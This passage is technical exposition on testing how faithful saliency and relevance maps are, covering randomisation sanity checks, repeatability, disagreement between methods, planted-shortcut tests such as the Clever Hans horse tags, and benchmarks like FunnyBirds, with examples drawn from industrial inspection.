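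Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) followed up their study of replacement values with *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, for which they built time series where they knew the location of the relevant pattern. Each series had 150 readings of random noise with one pattern, such as a pulse or a step, at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. The researchers scored relevance maps from three methods by how well each map located the pattern and by how much the network's confidence fell when they replaced the top-ranked readings.

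The location and removal scores correlated only weakly. Location scores were higher for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but removal scores often favored the other class's maps. These results came from nearly the easiest possible conditions, with one signal, one pattern and networks whose accuracy was almost always above 0.9.

The removal scores may still have been right. Baer and colleagues knew where they had put the pattern, but not which part of it the networks used. A network could distinguish a long step from a short one by using only the positions where the long one has extra readings. A faithful map would then miss much of the pattern. Knowing the pattern's position lets researchers check whether a map locates it, but to check faithfulness in the same way, they would have to know what the model uses.

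Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the metrics measure different things, as Shanklin and colleagues argued about the size and order of scores. But with six fills, two orders of removal and a handful of metrics, a supplier that chooses among them after running the test can nearly always find a combination under which its heatmaps look faithful. Fixing the combination beforehand prevents this.

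### What a test result has to specify

A deletion area can be interpreted only alongside the conditions that produced it, so Jia and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property of the model, the explanation method and the fill together. A usable result needs a record of the exact trained model, the output under test, and the mapping method with its baseline and settings. The record should describe the fill in physical terms ("average exhaust temperature", not "zero") and state whether the map used the same fill and whether that fill appeared in the training data. It should also include the order and size of the removal steps, the metric, the number of inputs, the results for each class, and the model's output on an input made entirely of fill. The areas for random and magnitude orders must be computed with the same fill. If anyone will rely on the size of the scores, the result also needs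 a tolerance.

One sentence can report the core of such a result. For example, the deletion area for the predicted class was 0.544, against 0.508 for a random order, using DenseNet from one stated random start, Grad-CAM at its last block of layers, zero fill in steps of 5%, and 198 wafers spread evenly over nine classes. The comparison shows that the map failed. A reader would learn nothing from "deletion area 0.544" alone, and would be misled by a blur-fill result given without the zero-fill one.

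## Randomisation and repeatability tests

Randomisation tests keep the input fixed, randomise the model's learned parameters and check whether the relevance map changes. They can expose an explanation method that ignores the model. They also need no replacement values for deleted inputs, whereas the result of a deletion test depends on which values are used.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions. The weight-randomisation test has five steps:

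1. Compute the map for one input and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, like those a network has before training.
3. Recompute the map for the same input and class.
4. Measure how similar it is to the original map.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no learned weights remain.

The result is a curve of similarity against the number of randomised layers. The usual similarity measures are rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch.

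For the label-randomisation test, the engineer randomly shuffles the "defective" and "sound" labels on the training photographs and trains a second network on the result. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A large network can do this by memorising individual images, but its predictions on new images are no better than chance. The engineer then compares the two networks' maps. This test requires a full training run, but it also works for models without layers, such as decision trees.

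A map that stays the same when a model's weights are randomised cannot explain what the model learned. Suppose two networks have the same design, but one detects scratches on brackets and the other detects the chalk circles around them. If randomising either network's weights leaves a method's map unchanged, the method must produce the same map for both, so nobody could use it to discover that the second network relies on chalk. The map might still highlight the scratch, but so would an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in any image without a trained model.

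### The 2018 results

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on a large ImageNet network, which they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every layer on the way back, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM one. Guided Backprop's maps are sharp and attractive, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector. In the label test, they still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit when the network had learned only shuffled labels.

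*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of the original result came from a bug in the 2018 code, which had kept Guided Backprop maps identical even after the early layers became random. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf randomised the last layer in their own implementation, the maps still didn't change, so the method's failure does not depend on the bug.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, a bird in one photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies slopes by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a dark background gets almost no relevance and a bright object gets a lot, even if the slopes are random. An engineer who displays only absolute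 scores therefore hides the signs, which responded most to the weights.

### Why some propagation rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several forms of relevance propagation, including the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. In the notation used earlier for the epsilon rule, it computes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ max(0, aᵢwᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, aₖwₖⱼ) ] × Rⱼ

Each fraction is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i in the layer below. The shares are never negative, and for each neuron j they add up to 1. The shares between two layers form a matrix, and the whole map is the product of these matrices, one per layer, applied to the relevance at the output.

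A product of many non-negative matrices tends towards rank one, so its columns all become multiples of a single column. The relevance pattern at the input is then the same whatever relevance enters at the output, and only its overall size can differ. Heatmap software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in size as well.

Two neurons per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose that at every layer the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table compares the results when all the relevance starts on the first output, say "scratch", and when it all starts on the second, "dent".

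| Layers passed | Starting from "scratch" | Starting from "dent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer replaces the two patterns with weighted averages of its columns. These averages lie between the columns, so the patterns move closer together, here by a factor of 0.3 per layer. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication keeps the result inside that cone and narrows it. Sixt and colleagues prove convergence for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In their simulations, convergence was exponentially fast.

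Negative shares can prevent the collapse, because a layer that has them can push two patterns further apart. The epsilon rule produced such shares in the two-thermometer alarm, where it returned 3 and −2 from one neuron. The rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input, which doesn't converge, when ε is negligible and the network contains only weighted sums, maximum functions and neurons that zero out negative sums. Agarwal and colleagues used the epsilon rule on the simulated chemical plant, so this objection doesn't apply to their scores. Readers can't tell whether it applies when a report says only "relevance propagation" and doesn't name the rule.

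Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem alone doesn't establish how far their maps collapse. Sixt and colleagues measured this by starting two random relevance patterns at the top of a network and comparing them on the way down. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. For the α = 1 rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, although it allows negative shares.

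They also compared the trained networks' maps for the correct class with their maps for a randomly chosen one. The converging methods produced almost identical maps, with an SSIM close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a picture containing a cat and a dog, the α = 1 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. On a bracket with both a scratch and a dent, such a method could highlight the same pixels for "scratch" as for "dent".

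Some practitioners use an epsilon-type rule for the last layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, this combination made the maps respond to randomisation, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions while the fine detail stayed the same. It did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

Guided Backprop doesn't fit the rank-one explanation, because its matrices contain negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both Guided Backprop and some forms of relevance propagation.

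### Objections to the weight test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backprop and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods under weight randomisation, but clearly better when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Binder and several co-authors helped invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the result, but their arguments can be checked independently.

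Their first argument concerns SSIM. For two map patches A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] × [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, so the second factor is also close to zero and the method gets an excellent score. Pure random noise would do as well as possible, despite having no connection with any network. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their advantage in the 2018 comparison may have come from the noise.

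The second argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of bare metal, the layers above can't respond to it, and a faithful map should give it no relevance before or after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula gives a probability of at most about 3% that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one.

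Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer, change even less. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then hardly change, and a method could only improve its score by becoming less faithful. Binder and colleagues accept that a map must depend on the weights, but conclude that the similarity score should be used only to pass or fail methods, not to rank them.

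This is a good argument against ranking the methods, but it doesn't answer Sixt and colleagues' criticism of the rules. Their cat-and-dog comparison used one trained network with its weights intact, so preserved signals from lower layers can't explain the result. The blurred-patch test may not detect the flaw, because in a photograph with one main object, a map that highlights the object for every class will still include pixels that matter for the correct class.

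The choice of task affects the weight test as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. They built tasks in which the correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps and doesn't isolate the later layers, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on training.

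In a factory image, a scratch on a plain metal plate may be the only visible structure, so similar relevance maps from trained and random networks are hard to interpret. A plate with both a scratch and a printed serial number is a better test image, because a network that has learned to find scratches should respond differently to the scratch and the number.

### Revised tests and current practice

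In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the weight test in two ways. The smooth version averages maps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the weights from the input upwards. Removing the noise worsened the results of the gradient methods most. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains part of the original ranking but not most of it.

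The efficient version drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when every weight is random:

score = ( ξ(random) − ξ(trained) ) / ξ(trained), with ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. If 70% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in each of three others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomisation spreads them evenly over the four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47. The test requires only two maps, so it takes little compute. But the histogram does not record position, so if randomisation moved a compact blob from one corner of the heatmap to the opposite corner, the score would be zero even though the map had responded to the weights.

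The efficient test ranked Guided Backprop above plain gradients, reversing a main result from 2018. In some settings, it also ranked a purely random map slightly above Grad-CAM, the epsilon rule or a smoothed gradient. Hedström and colleagues then scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed the same under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the revised tests came first in all 16 comparisons, often narrowly, but all three tests scored between about 0.52 and 0.74. Every method's explanations changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passed if the only question is whether they changed.

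Researchers were still running the weight test in 2025 and 2026. Few dispute that a map should depend on the weights, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the change. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' argument, and reports rank correlation and a measure of edge directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a new form of relevance propagation by randomising the last three layers. The same two measures stayed at about 1.00 and 0.99, which means practically no change, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A supplier could therefore report a pass or a failure from the same maps, depending on the measure.

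Cosine similarity can be high even when two maps rank their inputs in opposite orders. For example, maps with scores of (0.8, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.92 because all the scores are positive and nearly equal. In a real example from *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after full randomisation, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. The overlap is the better measure for an engineer who will look mainly at the brightest patches.

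Some papers check only the size of the scores. Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, explained an ultrasound classifier by masking layers of tissue and found that the average score fell more than a thousandfold when they randomised the classifier. This is weak evidence because the scores are changes in the model's output, so they shrink if a random network's output barely changes, whatever pattern they form.

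The weight test rules out methods that ignore the weights, and the label test rules out methods that ignore the link between inputs and labels, but a method can pass both and still give incorrect scores. For example, if the ranking in a perfectly faithful map were reversed, so that the most important sensor came last, the reversed map would change with the weights and labels exactly as the original does. It would pass both tests, although a deletion test would show that the ranking is wrong. Sarpong and Commey therefore call these checks necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026) uses them on a weather model only to confirm that the explanation software works.

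Faithfulness and randomisation tests also give different results in practice. In the climate study by Bommer and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation did well on faithfulness and poorly on randomisation, while plain and smoothed gradients showed the opposite pattern.

### Three kinds of repeatability

Randomisation tests look for change where a map ought to change. Repeatability tests look for agreement where a reader would expect it, and "the explanation is stable" can refer to any of three comparisons:

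| What changes | What stays the same | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise in the input | Model and explanation method | Rank correlation of the maps with and without noise |
| The random starting point (seed) of training | Data, network design, method and input | Rank correlation of the two models' maps, or seed agreement |
| The explanation method | Model and input | Share of the top k inputs that both maps contain |

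Stability under input noise matters to a technician because sensor readings vary even when the machine's state does not. If a small fluctuation in one sensor moves the top relevance score from the pump to the valve, the technician can't act on the map. The tester also has to record the model's output, because if the noise changes the forecast, a faithful map may have to change too.

As Yeh and colleagues noted, a constant map is perfectly stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) formalises this with a method that draws one random list of scores and returns it for every input and model. The list satisfies three of the paper's four reliability conditions, including stability under noise and under changes to the model, but gives no information about the input or the model. The near-constant Grad-CAM maps on wafers came close to this extreme. Passing a noise test shows only that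 noise of the tested size won't change the reader's conclusion.

The constant map fails the weight test because it stays the same when the weights are randomised. A method that draws fresh noise every time passes the weight test but fails the stability test. Running both tests rules out these two trivial cases, but not the reversed map.

### When retrained models disagree

Low seed agreement may occur because the trained models differ, even if the explanations are faithful. Suppose two thermometers on the same bearing always give the same reading. Training from one seed might produce an alarm that uses only thermometer 1, and training from another seed might produce one that uses only thermometer 2. The two alarms are equally accurate on all the recorded data. At 3 degrees above normal, their faithful maps are (3, 0) and (0, 3). Averaging them into (1.5, 1.5) would produce a map that is wrong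 about both alarms and would hide the fact that each alarm fails if the thermometer it uses fails.

An engineer can tell which explanation applies by changing one input at a time. If raising thermometer 1 alone changes the output of the first alarm but not the second, the models differ and the maps should differ too. If the outputs match for every such change but the maps don't, the method depends on details of the calculation that don't affect the result. The alpha-beta rule did this when it gave (1, 2) and (3, 0) for two versions of one alarm. Another check, which *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) attributes to Kindermans and colleagues, adds a constant to the inputs and adjusts the network to cancel it. The output stays the same, but some methods' maps change.

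Even when low agreement between seeds faithfully reflects differences between the models, a maintenance rule based on one model's map may not hold after retraining. Similarly, a sensor that only one of five equally accurate models uses is a doubtful clue to the physical cause of a fault.

Maps may agree closely across seeds because all the models learned the same valid feature or the same shortcut, such as the chalk circles. The method may also be tracing edges or large readings that would appear with any weights. Comparing the maps of two untrained networks gives a baseline. If these maps agree almost as well as those of the trained networks, the agreement has little to do with what the models learned.

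### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the scores themselves weren't comparable between methods. They looked instead at which inputs came top, in what order and with which sign. The basic measure based on these interviews is

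feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. Six explanation methods often disagreed in tests on four datasets. When the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. The samples are small and include no factories, but nothing suggests that industrial engineers have a better rule.

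Feature agreement should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. On average, two unrelated rankings of d inputs share a fraction k/d of their top k. This is about 10% for the top 5 of the chemical plant's 52 variables but 50% for the top 10 of 20 sensors, so an agreement of 60% would be strong evidence of similarity in the first case and almost none in the second.

Correct methods can disagree, as they did on the two-thermometer alarm. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods may share a baseline or reduce to nearly the same formula, as the epsilon rule and gradient-times-input do in many networks. A majority vote among such methods wrongly treats their results as independent.

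*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes disagreement between explanation methods a quantity that developers can reduce through training. This may help someone who needs a model that is easier to describe, but it makes agreement much less useful as an independent check. A supplier who reports that three methods agree should also report whether the model was trained to make them agree.

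## Tests on models with a known fault

Deletion and randomisation tests usually examine models whose reasoning nobody knows, so they can expose a bad relevance map but can't show what the correct one would look like. A tester can get around this by giving a model a fault on purpose and checking whether the map reveals it:

1. Plant a feature in the training data that predicts the label, such as a chalk circle on every photograph of a defective bracket, and train a model on the result.
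2. Confirm by intervention that the model uses the feature. Add it to inputs that lack it, or remove it from inputs that have it, and record how the output changes.
3. Compute relevance maps and check whether they mark the feature.

### Planting a shortcut and proving reliance

The second step is necessary because a model does not always use a feature that predicts its labels. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) separates the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the smaller set that the trained model uses. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier benchmark for assuming that a network uses all the planted information and nothing else. If a network uses only the first half of a planted pulse, a faithful map marks only that half, and the benchmark wrongly counts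 the unmarked half as a miss.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure reliance with a spurious score:

spurious score = (number of inputs that switch to class j when the feature is added) / (number of inputs tested)

Class j is the class that had the feature in training, and the test uses only inputs that lack the feature and that the model assigns to another class. For example, suppose a classifier accepts 200 brackets as sound. If a tester draws chalk circles on them and the classifier then rejects 180, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as relying on a feature if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores were below 0.1 for every planted feature and every class.

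A high score shows that the feature is enough to change the decision, but the model may use other evidence too. If a scratched bracket also has a chalk circle on it, a classifier might respond to both the scratch and the chalk, and a faithful map would mark both. A test that requires all the relevance to fall on the chalk would penalise this correct map.

The intervention must also leave everything else unchanged. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a study of detectors of faked speech, distinguishes reliance on a shortcut from domain shift, a change in the inputs that degrades almost any model, even one that learned the right features. If the tester photographs the chalk-marked brackets with a different camera, either the chalk or the camera could have changed the model's decisions.

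*ICON decomposition* (2026) trained a series of networks with a microscope artefact added to a growing share of the melanoma images, and the networks' reliance on the artefact grew with that share. Such a series shows how strong a shortcut must be before an explanation method detects it. Three existing methods that score human-named concepts instead of pixels showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between a clean model and one trained with the artefact in 40% of the melanoma images.

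### Overlap with a drawn defect

Many inspection datasets include outlines of the defects, drawn by people, and it is much easier to compare a map with an outline than to plant a fault. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* uses localisation accuracy as one of its four criteria for judging explanation methods. But the outline records where the defect is, which may not be where the model looks. Suppose one classifier detects scratches and another detects a tag in the corner of the photograph:

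| | Classifier uses the scratch | Classifier uses the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | High overlap with the scratch | Low overlap |
| Map that marks the scratch whatever the classifier does | High overlap | High overlap |

The overlap score penalises the second classifier's faithful map, the only map that would have exposed the fault, and rewards the unfaithful map that hides it. Overlap therefore measures plausibility, and is informative about faithfulness only if an intervention has already shown that the classifier uses the outlined region. In the MVTec tests, the map with the best overlap among the networks' own maps had the worst deletion area.

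*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* used outlines to test the detectors instead of the maps. It assumed the maps were accurate and used their mismatch with the outlines to measure how far detectors were right for the wrong reasons, so this measurement is only as reliable as the maps. The paper also found that combining several detectors, each with its own flaws, reduced the effect and improved the results.

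### The horse classifier

The best-known shortcut of this kind arose by accident. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on the test photographs.

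Relevance propagation marked the horse and rider for the deep network. For the Fisher vector classifier, it mostly marked the lower left corner of certain horse photographs, which had a small tag naming the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the researchers say nobody had noticed the tags.

The researchers then tested this suspicion by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". Both classifiers had learned from photographs with the same tags, yet only one relied on them. A tester who had planted the tags but not made these edits would have given the deep network's relevance map a lower score for not highlighting them.

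Test accuracy didn't reveal the fault because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this as a general problem, because validation and test data often contain the same false correlations as the training data.

Finding the tag this way required people to study individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image of a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the maps form distinct groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

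The analysis sorted the relevance maps for the horse class into four groups. Maps in the first group highlighted horses and riders, and those in the second highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of riding. The other two groups highlighted source tags, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones. The grouping revealed the shortcut even though no one had set the software to look for tags.

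It also found a fault in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed the fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

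Clustering works well when a shortcut appears in only some images of a class, because the relevance maps for those images differ from the rest. If every defective bracket had the same chalk mark, the maps might form only one group and nothing would stand out. A person still has to recognise that a group of maps is suspicious.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates more of this work for sound. The software extracts the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to find recurring descriptions. On datasets built with and without false correlations, it reliably uncovered learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. Machine sounds may be harder for it to handle, because a slight change in a motor's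 hum has no everyday name.

### Fine image detail in industrial inspection

The tag and the padding each had a place in the image, so an ordinary heatmap could mark them. The fine detail on which the product-inspection model of Kauffmann and colleagues relied was everywhere. The model is unsupervised, meaning that it learned without labels, and its anomaly score for an image x is roughly the squared distance to the nearest stored images u:

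score = soft minimum over j of Σᵢ (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)²

A sum over so many pixels can be large even if each difference is tiny. In a grey image of about 50,000 pixels, a scratch that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the score. A difference of 0.02 in every pixel, too faint for anyone to see, adds 50,000 × 0.0004 = 20.

On a heatmap, the scratch would be bright and the background would look almost empty, even though the background supplied nearly half the score. To trace the background relevance to fine detail, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step before the model that converts the image into a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and then back. The two conversions cancel out, so the score stays the same, but relevance propagation can stop between them and assign relevance to the wave patterns.

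The original resizing software picked single pixels, which preserves fine noise. The next table shows how switching to smoothed resizing affected the F1 scores of this detector and several others. F1 combines the share of defects caught with the share of rejected products that were defective, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoothed resizing |
|---|---|---|
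| Pixel distance, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| The same, with a blur step added | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Pixel distance, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Pixel distance, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore, with a blur step added | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Absolute differences give faint noise more weight. In the example, the scratch would contribute 50 and the noise 1,000, so the explanation predicts the steeper fall to 0.74. The repair also supports the explanation. Blurring every image at the model's input removed the fine detail and almost eliminated the loss. The F1 score on the original images rose slightly, so the detector had been using detail that it did not need.

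The result for fourth powers is harder to explain, because noise of 0.02 contributes practically nothing to that score, yet F1 still fell by 0.08. Smoothing may also have softened the defects, in which case part of the drop came from domain shift rather than reliance on background noise. Smoothing only the area outside each defect's outline would separate the two causes.

PatchCore is a much more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. Its fall to 0.85 shows that the weakness can also affect sophisticated methods.

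Pretrained networks can have their own shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined CLIP, a general-purpose network trained to match images with captions. Their maps suggested that it judged two garbage trucks similar because of a printed logo. To test this, they added a logo to every image in a truck-classification task, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy with the logos rose to 85.0%. They prefer to repair the pretrained network because otherwise everyone who builds on it has to find and correct the same flaw.

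### How often maps reveal a planted shortcut

These successes come from researchers who studied the maps closely and followed up what they saw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested how well maps work as a routine check. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When given the backgrounds alone, the network labelled 97% of them with the animal that had appeared there in training, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background.

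The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that put all the relevance on the background. For 13 of them, the structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70, far above chance. The other two, the squared and variance methods that had done best under ROAR, scored below 0.08. Their scores were probably low because they concentrate relevance on a few pixels and so can't resemble an evenly filled background. Both scored well against a second reference map, but the researchers had built that map partly from each method's own output.

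Maps were much less useful for finding a different fault, mislabelled training images. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared each mislabelled image's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps looked alike for every method, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so a person looking for labelling errors would see nothing unusual.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested three planted features: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. Each pair of figures below gives the similarity between a method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. The first figure is for a model that relied on the tag, and the second is for a clean model.

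| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

An engineer who sees the tag highlighted can't tell from the map whether the model relies on it. The first figures alone make the maps look reasonably good at detecting the tag, with Guided Backprop the best, but the second figures show that maps of clean models also marked the tag. For dog breeds, the clean model's gradient map matched the ideal more closely than the faulty model's did.

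Some of these false alarms may be less serious than they look. The spurious score counts only changed decisions, so a clean model's output could still shift slightly when a tag appears. A faithful map would then give the tag some relevance. Large empty areas shared by both maps could also raise their similarity. In either case, the engineer still needs an intervention to find out how much the tag matters.

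The blurred background was harder to detect. None of the map methods reliably showed that a model depended on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant but not which of their properties matters, so highlighted background pixels could mean blur, colour or an object. Kauffmann and colleagues succeeded with a similarly diffuse feature because they scored frequencies as well as pixels. In a factory, a change of lamp or a new lens might introduce this kind of feature.

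In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of faulty and clean models on images without the planted feature, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut. When the planted feature was a tag, similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. The lower figures don't prove this, since dissimilar maps might contain a clue, and the comparison needs a baseline from two clean models. But a map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer normally has no clean model to compare with.

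*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But Adebayo and colleagues also tested people, and a person noticing the fault is stronger evidence than a measurable difference between explanations.

In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient and smoothed-gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one with the background shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended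 it. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because those models gave visibly wrong answers.

In the 2022 study, only some of the 200 participants were told that the model might use a shortcut. Among those who saw smoothed-gradient maps, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 whether or not they had been warned, compared with 4 among people who saw only predictions. The maps raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model, even after a warning. The only group to reject it had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept named in advance affects the output. Participants in both studies were judging dog breeds, so experienced inspectors might do better on their own products.

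### Benchmarks with known answers

A planted shortcut gives the tester one correct answer, the location of the shortcut. To get a correct score for every part of an image, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each defined by a combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the pictures are computer graphics, the software can draw a bird without its beak. The training images included birds with missing parts, so such a bird isn't off-distribution.

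The reference scores come from the model, not from the recipe for the pictures. The software removes each part in turn and records how far the score for the correct species falls. It then compares the order of these falls with the order of the relevance scores, using the rank correlation ρ:

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average of ρ over the test images)

If the true order is beak, wings, feet, eyes, tail and a map swaps only beak and wings, ρ is 0.9 and correctness is 0.95. An unrelated order gives a correctness of about 0.5 on average.

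Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and all of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered more. Integrated Gradients did best on average among methods that work with any network, although the ranking varied between networks. The reference scores measure only the effect of removing one part at a time, so they can mislead when parts interact, as duplicate sensors do. Hesse and colleagues also point out that invented birds lack many of the difficulties of real photographs.

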